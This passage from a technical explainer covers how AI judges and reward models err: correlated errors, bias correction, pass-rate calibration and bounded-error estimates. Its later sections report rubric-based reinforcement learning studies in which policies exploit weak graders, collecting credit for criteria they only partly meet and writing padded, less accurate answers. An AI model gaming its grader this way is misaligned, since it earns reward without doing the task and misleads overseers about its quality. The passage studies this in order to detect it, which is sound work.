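Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the judges came from different companies, and a panel with the best judge from each company had only 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

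Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't choose. But the effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

Judges can also share a tendency to approve. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary of research at the National University of Singapore, reports that judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a judge with exactly those rates is 88.9% accurate overall. Majority voting helped only slightly, because most of the judges missed the same mistakes. The researchers suggest letting a minority of judges veto an output instead.

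### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each judge's error rates without correct labels. The method starts with rough labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each judge is wrong. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to judges who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

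Counting the unknowns shows when this can work. Suppose two judges each answer yes or no to whether an output is good. Each judge has two unknown rates, the chance of saying yes to a good output and the chance of saying yes to a bad one. The share of outputs that are good is also unknown, which makes five unknowns in total. The data are the frequencies of the four possible results (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), and only three of these are free to vary because all four add up to 1.

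| Judges | Free frequencies | Unknowns, independent errors | Unknowns, any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 31 |

Three judges provide just enough data to estimate their error rates without labels if their errors are independent given the true answer. If the errors can depend on one another in arbitrary ways, there are always too many unknowns, no matter how many judges there are.

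The calculation is simple if each judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs. Let a judge's edge be twice its accuracy minus 1, so that it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For two independent judges,

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (first judge's edge) × (second judge's edge)

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of outputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products of their edges are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of judge 1's edge is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so its edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. With only judges 1 and 2, the developer would know only that the product of their edges is 0.48, which is true of many pairs of edges.

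Even with three judges, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates as accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The agreement rate between two judges depends on the product of their edges over guessing, which stays the same if both edges change sign. The developer has to assume that the judges are better than guessing, because the verdicts cannot confirm it.

Shared errors distort the accuracy estimates more. Suppose three judges are each 80% accurate, but judges 2 and 3 always give the same verdict, while judge 1's errors are independent of theirs. Judge 1 agrees with each of the others 68% of the time, and they agree with each other 100% of the time. The calculation then overestimates the accuracy of judges 2 and 3 at 100% and underestimates that of judge 1, the only independent judge, at 68%.

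Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding judges may not help. In their example, every judge is better than guessing, but on some outputs most of the judges agree on the wrong answer. A method that assumes the judges are independent treats this agreement as overwhelming evidence, and its error rate never falls to zero, even with an unlimited number of judges.

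Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* describes a model that estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, and reports that it improved accuracy by 9% to 14% over weighted majority voting. The model has fewer unknowns than one that allows any form of dependence, because it considers only pairs, but a developer without labels can't be sure that this restriction is right. In Kohli's experiment, Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on one dataset (70.7% compared with 72.0%) and slightly better on another.

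### Clusters of reward models

When no true reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering reward models that are a small EPIC distance apart. They expect larger clusters to be correct more often because several methods arrived at a similar result.

Agreement between methods is evidence that they are right if they err independently, because there are many ways to be wrong and two wrong methods will rarely match. Suppose each method has a 50% chance of finding the right reward and otherwise picks one of ten wrong ones at random. Two methods both find the right reward 25% of the time and pick the same wrong one 2.5% of the time, so when they match, there is a 91% chance that they are right. With three matching methods, the chance is 99%.

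Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment shows the promise of this idea and a problem with it. With random coverage, the regression and preference models were 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward, so by the triangle inequality they were at most 0.105 apart. The two models learned from demonstrations were at least 0.2 from each other and even further from the first pair. Someone who couldn't see the true reward would have been right to pick the closest pair. But Mirage, the reward with one badly wrong spot, was only 0.017 from the true reward on the same coverage, so it would have been grouped with the two good models even though policies trained on it were among the worst.

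The two good models also agreed because both had learned from data generated by the true reward. If the data had come from people who overvalue long answers, both models could have learned that preference and been just as close together. Using different training methods doesn't help if the data don't determine which rewards are correct. In the example with steps a, b and c, every method that fits the three recorded totals with the smoothest possible rewards gives the same wrong answer. A hundred such models would have zero distance between them, and all would rank bbb above bcc.

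Kohli's results suggest that AI graders are closer to sharing the same errors than to making independent ones, even when they come from different companies. Agreement among many graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right, unless the developer has reason to think their errors have different causes.

The distance between models is more informative. If two reward models are 0.4 apart, at least one of them must be 0.2 or more from the true reward, whatever the true reward is. A developer can then have people start by examining the cases on which the two models differ most.

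## Separating quality from bias with a few trusted labels

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone can't show how strongly an AI judge favours elaborate answers, however many a developer collects. A developer who suspects this bias therefore can't correct the scores by estimating it from comparisons alone and subtracting it. A few labels from a trusted source can help, and so can choosing different things to compare.

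### Why more comparisons don't help

Xu and colleagues add two terms to the Bradley-Terry model. When a judge sees answer a first and answer b second,

P(a preferred to b) = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

Here θ is an answer's true quality, and x is a feature such as elaboration (1 for an elaborate answer, 0 for a terse one). The judge's preference for that feature is c, and its preference for whichever answer comes first is κ. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a total of 0 to 50% and a total of 1 to 73%.

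Now take any number δ, add δx to every answer's quality, and replace c with c − δ. The total, leaving out κ, becomes

(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b)

The δ terms cancel, so every comparison has the same probability as before, and no set of comparisons provides evidence for one value of c over another.

For example, suppose answer A is elaborate and answer B is terse. A judge with no preference about order picks A 73% of the time, so the total must be 1. At least three explanations fit:

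| Quality of A minus quality of B | Preference for elaboration, c | Total | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | B |

A million more comparisons would estimate the 73% more precisely, but they wouldn't show which row is true. Adding more answers doesn't help either, because each one has its own unknown quality. The comparisons identify only an answer's apparent quality, θ + cx, much as the episode totals identified only some combinations of step rewards. The comparisons do identify κ, because the developer can show the same two answers in both orders.

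Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 pools of answers, using verdicts from four open-weight judges. The pools ranged from 16 answers with 240 comparisons to 80 answers with 6,320 comparisons. For each pool, they changed c by up to 1 in either direction, refitted the qualities, and measured how much worse the model fitted the verdicts. The difference was zero to four decimal places in every pool.

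### What a correction assumes

A program that fits this model still produces a single value of c because it starts from a prior, an assumption about which values are likely. Xu and colleagues use a prior in which quality and elaboration are unrelated, so if the apparent quality of elaborate answers is on average 1.5 points higher than that of terse ones, the program attributes nearly all of the difference to bias.

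They first tested this correction on data built to satisfy its assumption. Each answer described the Moon in six statements, taken from lists of 12 true and 12 false ones, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In about half of the answers, chosen without regard to quality, each statement also had an authoritative-sounding clause that added no content. Each pool had 30 answers, of which exactly five had no false statements. The score was top-5 recall, the share of those five that the judge's comparisons put in the top five.

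Xu and colleagues tested fifteen judges. Five were competent but favoured elaboration, and the correction helped all of them:

| Judge | Pools | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The gains are statistically significant only for the two judges with ten pools. The exact test Xu and colleagues used can't reach significance with five pools or fewer, no matter how large the gain is.

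Seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five of the best answers without correction, so the correction could not improve their recall. Some of them judged only one or two pools, which is too few to show that they have no bias. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred terse answers, the correction lowered recall from 0.93 to 0.87.

Xu and colleagues then turned to datasets in which nobody had separated length from quality. One was LLMBar, a set of paired answers with human labels, which includes some subsets designed to make the worse answer look attractive. In one of these subsets, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was better only 13% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised its agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, where GPT-4o-mini showed no excess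 preference for length, the correction hardly changed agreement. However, Xu and colleagues used human labels to fit the correction, so these results don't show that a developer could have found it from comparisons alone.

On two other datasets, the correction made the rankings worse. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tend to be better, and recall fell from 0.52 to 0.43. In Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, recall of the best two fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is harder to interpret because its "correct" ranking comes from GPT-4, which also ranks detailed answers higher. The correction may have removed either a real sign of quality or a bias that is also present in GPT-4's rankings.

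In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and elaboration rose, and eventually it did harm. The correlation at which harm began ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on how biased the judge was and how many answers each pool had. A developer therefore can't apply a fixed threshold, and measuring the correlation requires knowing the answers' quality.

### Trusted anchors

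One remedy is to get trusted labels, from people or a stronger judge, for a few pairs of answers, which Xu and colleagues call anchors. The developer ranks the answers with and without the correction, and uses the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one.

Xu and colleagues tested this rule 6,000 times for each number of anchors, using some pools where elaboration was unrelated to quality and others where it was a sign of quality.

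| Anchors | Correction used when it would help | Harmful corrections, out of 6,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 |
| 10 | 34% | 0 |
| 20 | 49% | 0 |
| 40 | 59% | 0 |

The rule rarely does harm, but it misses much of the benefit. Even with 40 anchors, average recall on the pools where the correction helps was 0.76, compared with 0.85 if the developer had always used the correction. The 6,000 decisions reuse only 60 pools, so the zeros are compatible with the rule failing on up to 6% of pools.

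Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as all the cheap judge's comparisons for one pool. A developer can spread that cost over many pools, provided elaboration relates to quality in the same way in all of them.

The rule also depends on the anchors being right and representative. If the anchors come from a stronger judge that also favours elaboration, the rule will tend to reject a correction that the developer needs. If the better answer is terse more often in the anchors than in the rest of the task, the rule may accept a harmful correction.

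Labels can easily become correlated with style, as public datasets show. Chen and colleagues, who found that AI judges often miss real changes in edited scientific claims, trained simple predictors that used only surface features such as length and punctuation. On four public sets of paired answers, these predictors matched between 55% and 67% of the labels, where guessing would match 50%. RewardBench tries to prevent this in one part of the benchmark by making sure that the preferred answers are no longer than the rejected ones. But over the whole released set, picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. Anchors should therefore include both pairs in which the better answer is elaborate and pairs in which it is terse.

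### The same content in two styles

In the other remedy, the developer writes each answer in both a terse and an elaborate style, and the judge compares the two versions. The model assigns both the same quality θ, so the quality terms cancel and only c and κ remain.

In the example of answers A and B, suppose the judge also prefers the elaborate version of an answer to its terse version 73% of the time. Then c is 1, only the middle row of the table fits, and A and B are equally good.

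Xu and colleagues repeated their experiment with these paired renderings. To measure the evidence about c, they divided the probability of the verdicts under the best value of c by their probability under the worst value in the tested range, then took the natural logarithm to get a result in nats.

| Contents, each in two styles | Evidence about c, separate qualities | Evidence about c, shared qualities |
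|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 0 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 0 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 0 | 172.7 |

Both columns use the same verdicts. With only eight contents, the best value of c makes the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst value does. All of that information comes from assuming the two versions are equally good.

This assumption is easy to violate. Chen and colleagues planned to include edits that made a claim longer without changing what it said, but the edits often added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Annotators judged that 67.4% of the first 46 padded claims differed in strength from the originals. Filtering out such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether naming something more precisely changes a claim. Chen and colleagues excluded both kinds of lengthening edit from their results. A developer who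 uses paired renderings should therefore ask people whether the two versions say the same thing.

The model also assumes that elaboration adds the same amount to every answer's score. The developer has to choose the right feature to vary, too. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of equal quality, it chose the more elaborate answer every time but marked down answers padded with obvious filler. A developer who tested only filler would have concluded that the judge had no bias towards longer answers.

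### Removing bias without losing real differences

Correcting for elaboration doesn't help if the judge misses differences in what the answers claim. The seven judges in the study by Chen and colleagues found some kinds of change much harder to notice than others:

| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Extending the claim to a related field | 44.5% |
| Strengthening a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
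| Removing the conditions under which the effect was observed | 37.9% |
| Adding an intensifier such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Harmless changes of wording or format | 5.5% |

All seven judges reacted more often to edits that broadened a claim than to edits that made it more confident, although the difference was tiny for one judge. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the real changes. A policy trained on these verdicts would often go unpenalized for sounding more certain than its evidence allows. Developers can run this kind of test before using a judge, if people first confirm which edits should change the verdict.

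An instruction to ignore style can make a judge less sensitive to real differences. Zhao and colleagues tested this with five increasingly strict prompts on their pairs in which the answer with citations leaves out a step of the evidence. Under the second-strictest prompt, which tells the judge to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it 79.0% of the time. Under the strictest prompt, meant as a stress test, these two judges chose the complete answer between 11% and 15% of the time, and GPT-5.5 chose it 2% of the time.

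The usual checks would have missed this, because the judges had stopped favouring citations and still picked the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other answer was plainly wrong. They judged less accurately only when the answers differed moderately in quality, and a policy needs to learn from those differences once it has stopped making obvious mistakes.

A judge's tie is reasonable when people can't choose between the two answers either. In a set of pairs with very slight differences, at least one human annotator called a tie 96% of the time, and the judges' ties mostly matched. For pairs with a missing step, at least one annotator called a tie only 9% of the time, so most of the judges' ties there were errors.

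Having a model remove the citations first avoided most of these false ties, but it cost more than five times as much as a single judgement. That model also records which evidence is missing, so it may be doing part of the judging itself.

### Correcting a pass rate

Trusted labels can also correct the share of outputs that a judge passes. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The outputs it passes are a mixture of good ones and mistakes:

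observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI judges. People label a calibration set of outputs, and comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels gives estimates of its sensitivity and specificity.

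Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 70% of a model's outputs. The true share of good outputs is then (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.4/0.6, or 67%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 667 are good, and the judge passes 600 of them along with 100 of the 333 bad ones.

The formula corrects only the average. It doesn't show which 100 of the 700 outputs that passed are bad, so a policy trained on the individual verdicts still gets rewarded for them.

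### When the policy changes

The correction is valid only while the judge's error rates stay the same. Training on the judge's verdicts tends to lower its specificity, because the policy is rewarded for bad outputs that pass and learns to produce more of them. If specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and the judge still passes 70% of outputs, the true rate is (0.7 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) = 50%.

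| Out of 1,000 outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 667 | 500 |
| Good outputs passed | 600 | 450 |
| Bad outputs passed | 100 | 250 |
| All outputs passed | 700 | 700 |
| Share of passed outputs that are good | 86% | 64% |

A developer who relied on the old calibration would report 67% both times. Using the last row, the developer could check for this error with few human labels. Among 100 randomly chosen outputs that the new policy produced and the judge passed, people should find about 86 good ones if nothing has changed and about 64 if specificity has fallen to 0.5.

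Using the same prompts doesn't protect against this problem, because a new policy can answer them in a different style, and the judge's bias may depend on style (*Causal Judge Evaluation*, 2025). The paper's method checks, for each new policy, whether the difference between the true labels and the calibrated scores averages zero. If the average isn't zero, the developer should recalibrate or avoid reporting an absolute score.

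Checking the judge's accuracy isn't enough either. Suppose half of all outputs are good. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 are both right 80% of the time. But the second judge passes only 40% of the outputs, and correcting that figure with the first judge's error rates gives a true rate of 17% instead of 50%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) similarly proves that, for judges that give probabilities, the change in accuracy between two domains isn't enough to tell whether scores recalibrated in one domain are still valid in the other.

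A judge's error rates can also differ sharply between two models that answer the same questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table gives sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good answers from bad.

| Subject | Judge | Answers from Gemma 3 | Answers from Qwen 2.5 |
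|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

This number is also the denominator of the correction formula, so when it is small, calibration errors have a large effect on the result. In the case study, one comparison that used the same calibration for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before sharing a calibration between them, which uses some of the labels that sharing is meant to save.

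### When a corrected judge beats human labels

A developer with 200 human-labeled outputs could skip the judge and report the share that people called good. If the true rate is 67%, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points. If the developer instead uses the same labels to calibrate the judge from the earlier example, and then corrects its pass rate on an unlimited number of outputs, the margin is about 8 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise here.

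Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected pass rate has the smaller margin. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.854, and the true rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. With both at 0.9, the corrected pass rate has the smaller margin if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

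A weaker judge can still help if the developer uses it to adjust the human estimate instead of replacing it. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Fiedler also tested, does this:

estimate = share of labelled outputs that are good + λ × (pass rate on all outputs − pass rate on labelled outputs)

Suppose people call 60% of the labelled outputs good, and the judge passes 66% of the labelled outputs but 70% of all outputs. The labelled sample was probably a little worse than average, so the method adds a fraction λ of the 4-point difference to the human estimate. With λ = 0.5, the estimate rises to 62%. With λ = 0, it stays at 60%. The method picks the λ that makes the margin of error smallest. For the judge in the example, the margin falls from 6.5 points to about 5.

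For this to work, the labelled outputs must be a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. Lee and colleagues show that the adjusted estimate becomes biased if the true rate differs between the two sets, while their formula remains correct as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Those error rates may change as a policy is trained, so it is safer to label fresh outputs from each new policy.

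### Judges with bounded error

Sometimes a developer knows only that the judge's error rates are no worse than certain limits. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show what this implies. If sensitivity is at least a, specificity is at least b, and the judge passes a share p of the outputs, then

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ true rate ≤ p/a

With p = 0.7, a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the true rate is between 57% and 78%. It is 78% if the judge passes 90% of the good outputs and none of the bad ones, and 57% if it passes all of the good outputs and 30% of the bad ones. No method can narrow this range without more information. If the developer fears that training has lowered specificity to as little as 0.5, the range widens to between 40% and 78%.

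Without limits on the judges' error rates, the true rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, however many judges the developer uses. Assuming that judges pass good outputs at least as often as bad ones doesn't help, because a judge that passes both equally often also satisfies that assumption.

Knowing the maximum error rate of a panel's unanimous passes can be useful even when its judges make the same mistakes. Suppose trusted labels show that at least 95% of the outputs every judge passes are good, and the judges unanimously pass half of all outputs. Then at least 47.5% of all outputs are good. This bound doesn't require the judges' errors to be independent, as Dawid and Skene's method does, but the 95% figure has to hold for the outputs the developer is now evaluating.

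*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small labelled set to choose the limits. If a judge flags 18 of 20 known failures, the default method assumes the judge catches between about 78% and 94% of all failures when estimating how often the model fails. On tests with toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Setting separate limits for outputs on which the judge was more or less confident raised the reduction to about 30% when labels were scarce. Because these are squared errors, the typical error fell by only about 5% and 16%.

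Limits that exclude the judge's real error rates can bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues prove that if a developer fixes the rates at slightly wrong values, the bias remains however many outputs the judge and the human labellers assess. With few labels, the limits can still help by reducing random error more than they add bias, but with enough labels the developer would do better without them. When failures are rare, most of the bias comes from misjudging how often the judge flags good outputs, so the developer most needs to measure that rate accurately.

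## A stronger judge in place of the truth during training

Having people label answers from every new version of a policy is expensive, so many researchers use a stronger AI judge instead. They train the policy on a cheap grader's scores and, every few dozen steps, have the judge score the policy's latest answers. The judge's scores play no part in training.

For open-ended tasks, using a stronger judge is the closest available equivalent to the hidden-reward experiments in simulators. But the judge can be wrong, whereas a simulator's reward function is right by definition, as is a gold reward model that produced the training labels.

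### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubrics suit this experiment because researchers can compare two judges on every criterion as well as on the total score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. The grader sets g_k to 1 if the criterion is true of the answer and to 0 if it isn't. The reward is

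R = (sum of w_k g_k over positive criteria + sum of |w_k|(1 − g_k) over negative criteria) / (sum of all |w_k|)

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Careful grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the maximum daily dose | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Warns that other medicines may contain paracetamol | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Claims that the drug has no side effects | −2 | 0 | 0 |
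| Reward | | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The answer gives the right dose, but its warning is only "be careful with other medicines". The careful grader scores the answer (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. The lenient grader accepts the vague warning and scores the answer 1.0, so training on the lenient grader's scores gives a policy no extra reward for writing the proper warning.

### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud's team trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. The reference judge was a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

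To find out how much of the policy's progress was real, they calculated an exploitation rate every 25 training steps, using 300 test questions per subject:

1. Find the criteria that the training grader credits now but didn't credit at the previous check.
2. Among these, find the ones that all three panel members reject.
3. Divide the total weight of the rejected criteria by the total weight of all the newly credited ones.

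If the policy gains credit for the dose (weight 5) and the warning (weight 3), and the whole panel rejects the warning, the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

| | Weak, medicine | Strong, medicine | Weak, science | Strong, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
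| Exploitation rate during training | 39% to 65% | 15–21% | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

The rate climbed during training with the weak grader. With the strong grader, it fluctuated within the range shown and had no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, which might have seemed good enough to a developer who tested it. By the end of training, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of what the grader newly credited.

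A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy is exploiting the grader more. If a policy gains 60 real credits and 40 false ones between two checks, the rate is 40%. If it later gains 20 real credits and 40 false ones, the rate is 67%, even though it is gaining false credits no faster. It therefore helps to compare the rewards too. In the weak medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had fallen to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak grader's reward kept rising, so false credits were accumulating.

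### How far to trust the panel

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provided one check on the panel. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about 19% of its gain (the paper's text gives 25%, which doesn't match its scores). The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. These results support the panel's verdict on the weak grader, but they aren't fully independent evidence because another language model, GPT-4.1, decided whether the answers met the physicians' criteria.

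The comparison with human experts is less reassuring. Medical and science experts marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as passed or failed. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the experts' marks with each model's using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall and weights passes and failures equally. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, the strong grader about 80, and the weak grader 74.5 to 76.3.

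By this measure, the panel was no closer to the experts than the strong training grader. These figures therefore give no reason to trust the panel over the strong grader when the two disagree, and some of the 15–28% exploitation in the strong runs may be the panel's mistakes. The evidence against the weak grader is stronger, since it was clearly further from the experts. But the experts marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and nobody has measured how well the panel judges answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a grader.

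The two graders also made the same kinds of mistake. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each of 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, such as listing two symptoms instead of three.
- In 34.6%, the grader credited something that the answer implied but never stated.
- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

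The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but their distribution across categories was nearly the same. Some of this similarity may come from the method, because the categories are broad and models did the sorting. If the similarity is real, a stronger grader has the same weaknesses to a lesser degree, and the frontier models on the panel may have them too.

### A perfect grader with an incomplete rubric

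Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the three panel models to compare the original policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the strong medical grader. When the models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. When the same models judged the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original policy on 78.4%. Without the rubric, they also rated both policies from 1 to 7:

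| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. These criteria made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or other faults made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

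Better grading can't fix this, because two answers with the same values of g_k get the same reward, whatever else they contain. An answer to the paracetamol question could fully meet all three criteria and also say that the drug cures infections. A flawless grader would still give it 1.0, and the exploitation rate would be zero, because the panel would agree with every credit.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that asks only for the capital of France, and so gives full marks to an answer that correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. Fixing this requires changing the rubric. The paper's method uses one language model to write bad answers that satisfy the current rubric, check that they really are bad, and revise the rubric to catch them. With rubrics revised for up to seven rounds, GPT-4.1-mini picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the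 time, compared with 70.1% when it used rubrics written in one go. But this process can find only the defects that the rubric-writing model recognises.

It is uncertain how much worse the trained policy's answers really were, partly because the instructions for judging without a rubric were not neutral. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The correctness scale also counted errors, so an answer nearly three times as long would get a lower mark even if the same share of its claims were false. That seems to be roughly what happened, since the number of false claims tended to rise as answers met more of the "contains" criteria, while the share of claims that were false hardly changed. No people compared the two sets of answers.

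Still, two other results point to the rubric as a cause. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, and on its questions the overall rating fell by only 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the original questions. The strong grader reduced the fall in the overall rating from 2.26 to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but the judges without a rubric still preferred the original policy in all four training runs.

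### Comparing the policy with itself

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its instructions:

1. Show the policy a question and its rubric, and sample ten answers.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy gives these answers when it can see the rubric.
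3. Calculate the same average for the same answers when it can see only the question.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.4. A gap close to zero means that the policy already tends to write the same thing without the rubric as it would with it.

In each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, then stalled or widened at about the time the panel's reward peaked. The weak grader's own reward was highest at or near the end of training, so it didn't show that the panel's reward had peaked. In the medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when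 relying on the weak grader.

The gap works as a warning because the policy could already write good answers when it saw the rubric. In the weak medical run, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while answers written without the rubric never scored above 0.38. If training had made both kinds of answer worse in the same way, the gap would have closed and given no warning. Researchers can rule this out only by having someone judge the answers, so measuring the gap reduces the need for a panel but doesn't remove it.

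The gap also can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric, because it is measured against whatever the policy writes when it tries to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the original policy.

### What diverging scores prove

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a different policy, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini was again the training grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, was the reference judge. Every 20 steps, both judges scored the policy's answers to questions outside the training data. On hard medical questions from HealthBench, the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the reference score fell about 22 points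 from its peak.

They argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain why one curve rises while the other falls. If a judge always scores 10 points too high, its whole curve shifts up by 10 points but still rises and falls with quality. At least one judge's bias must therefore have changed during training.

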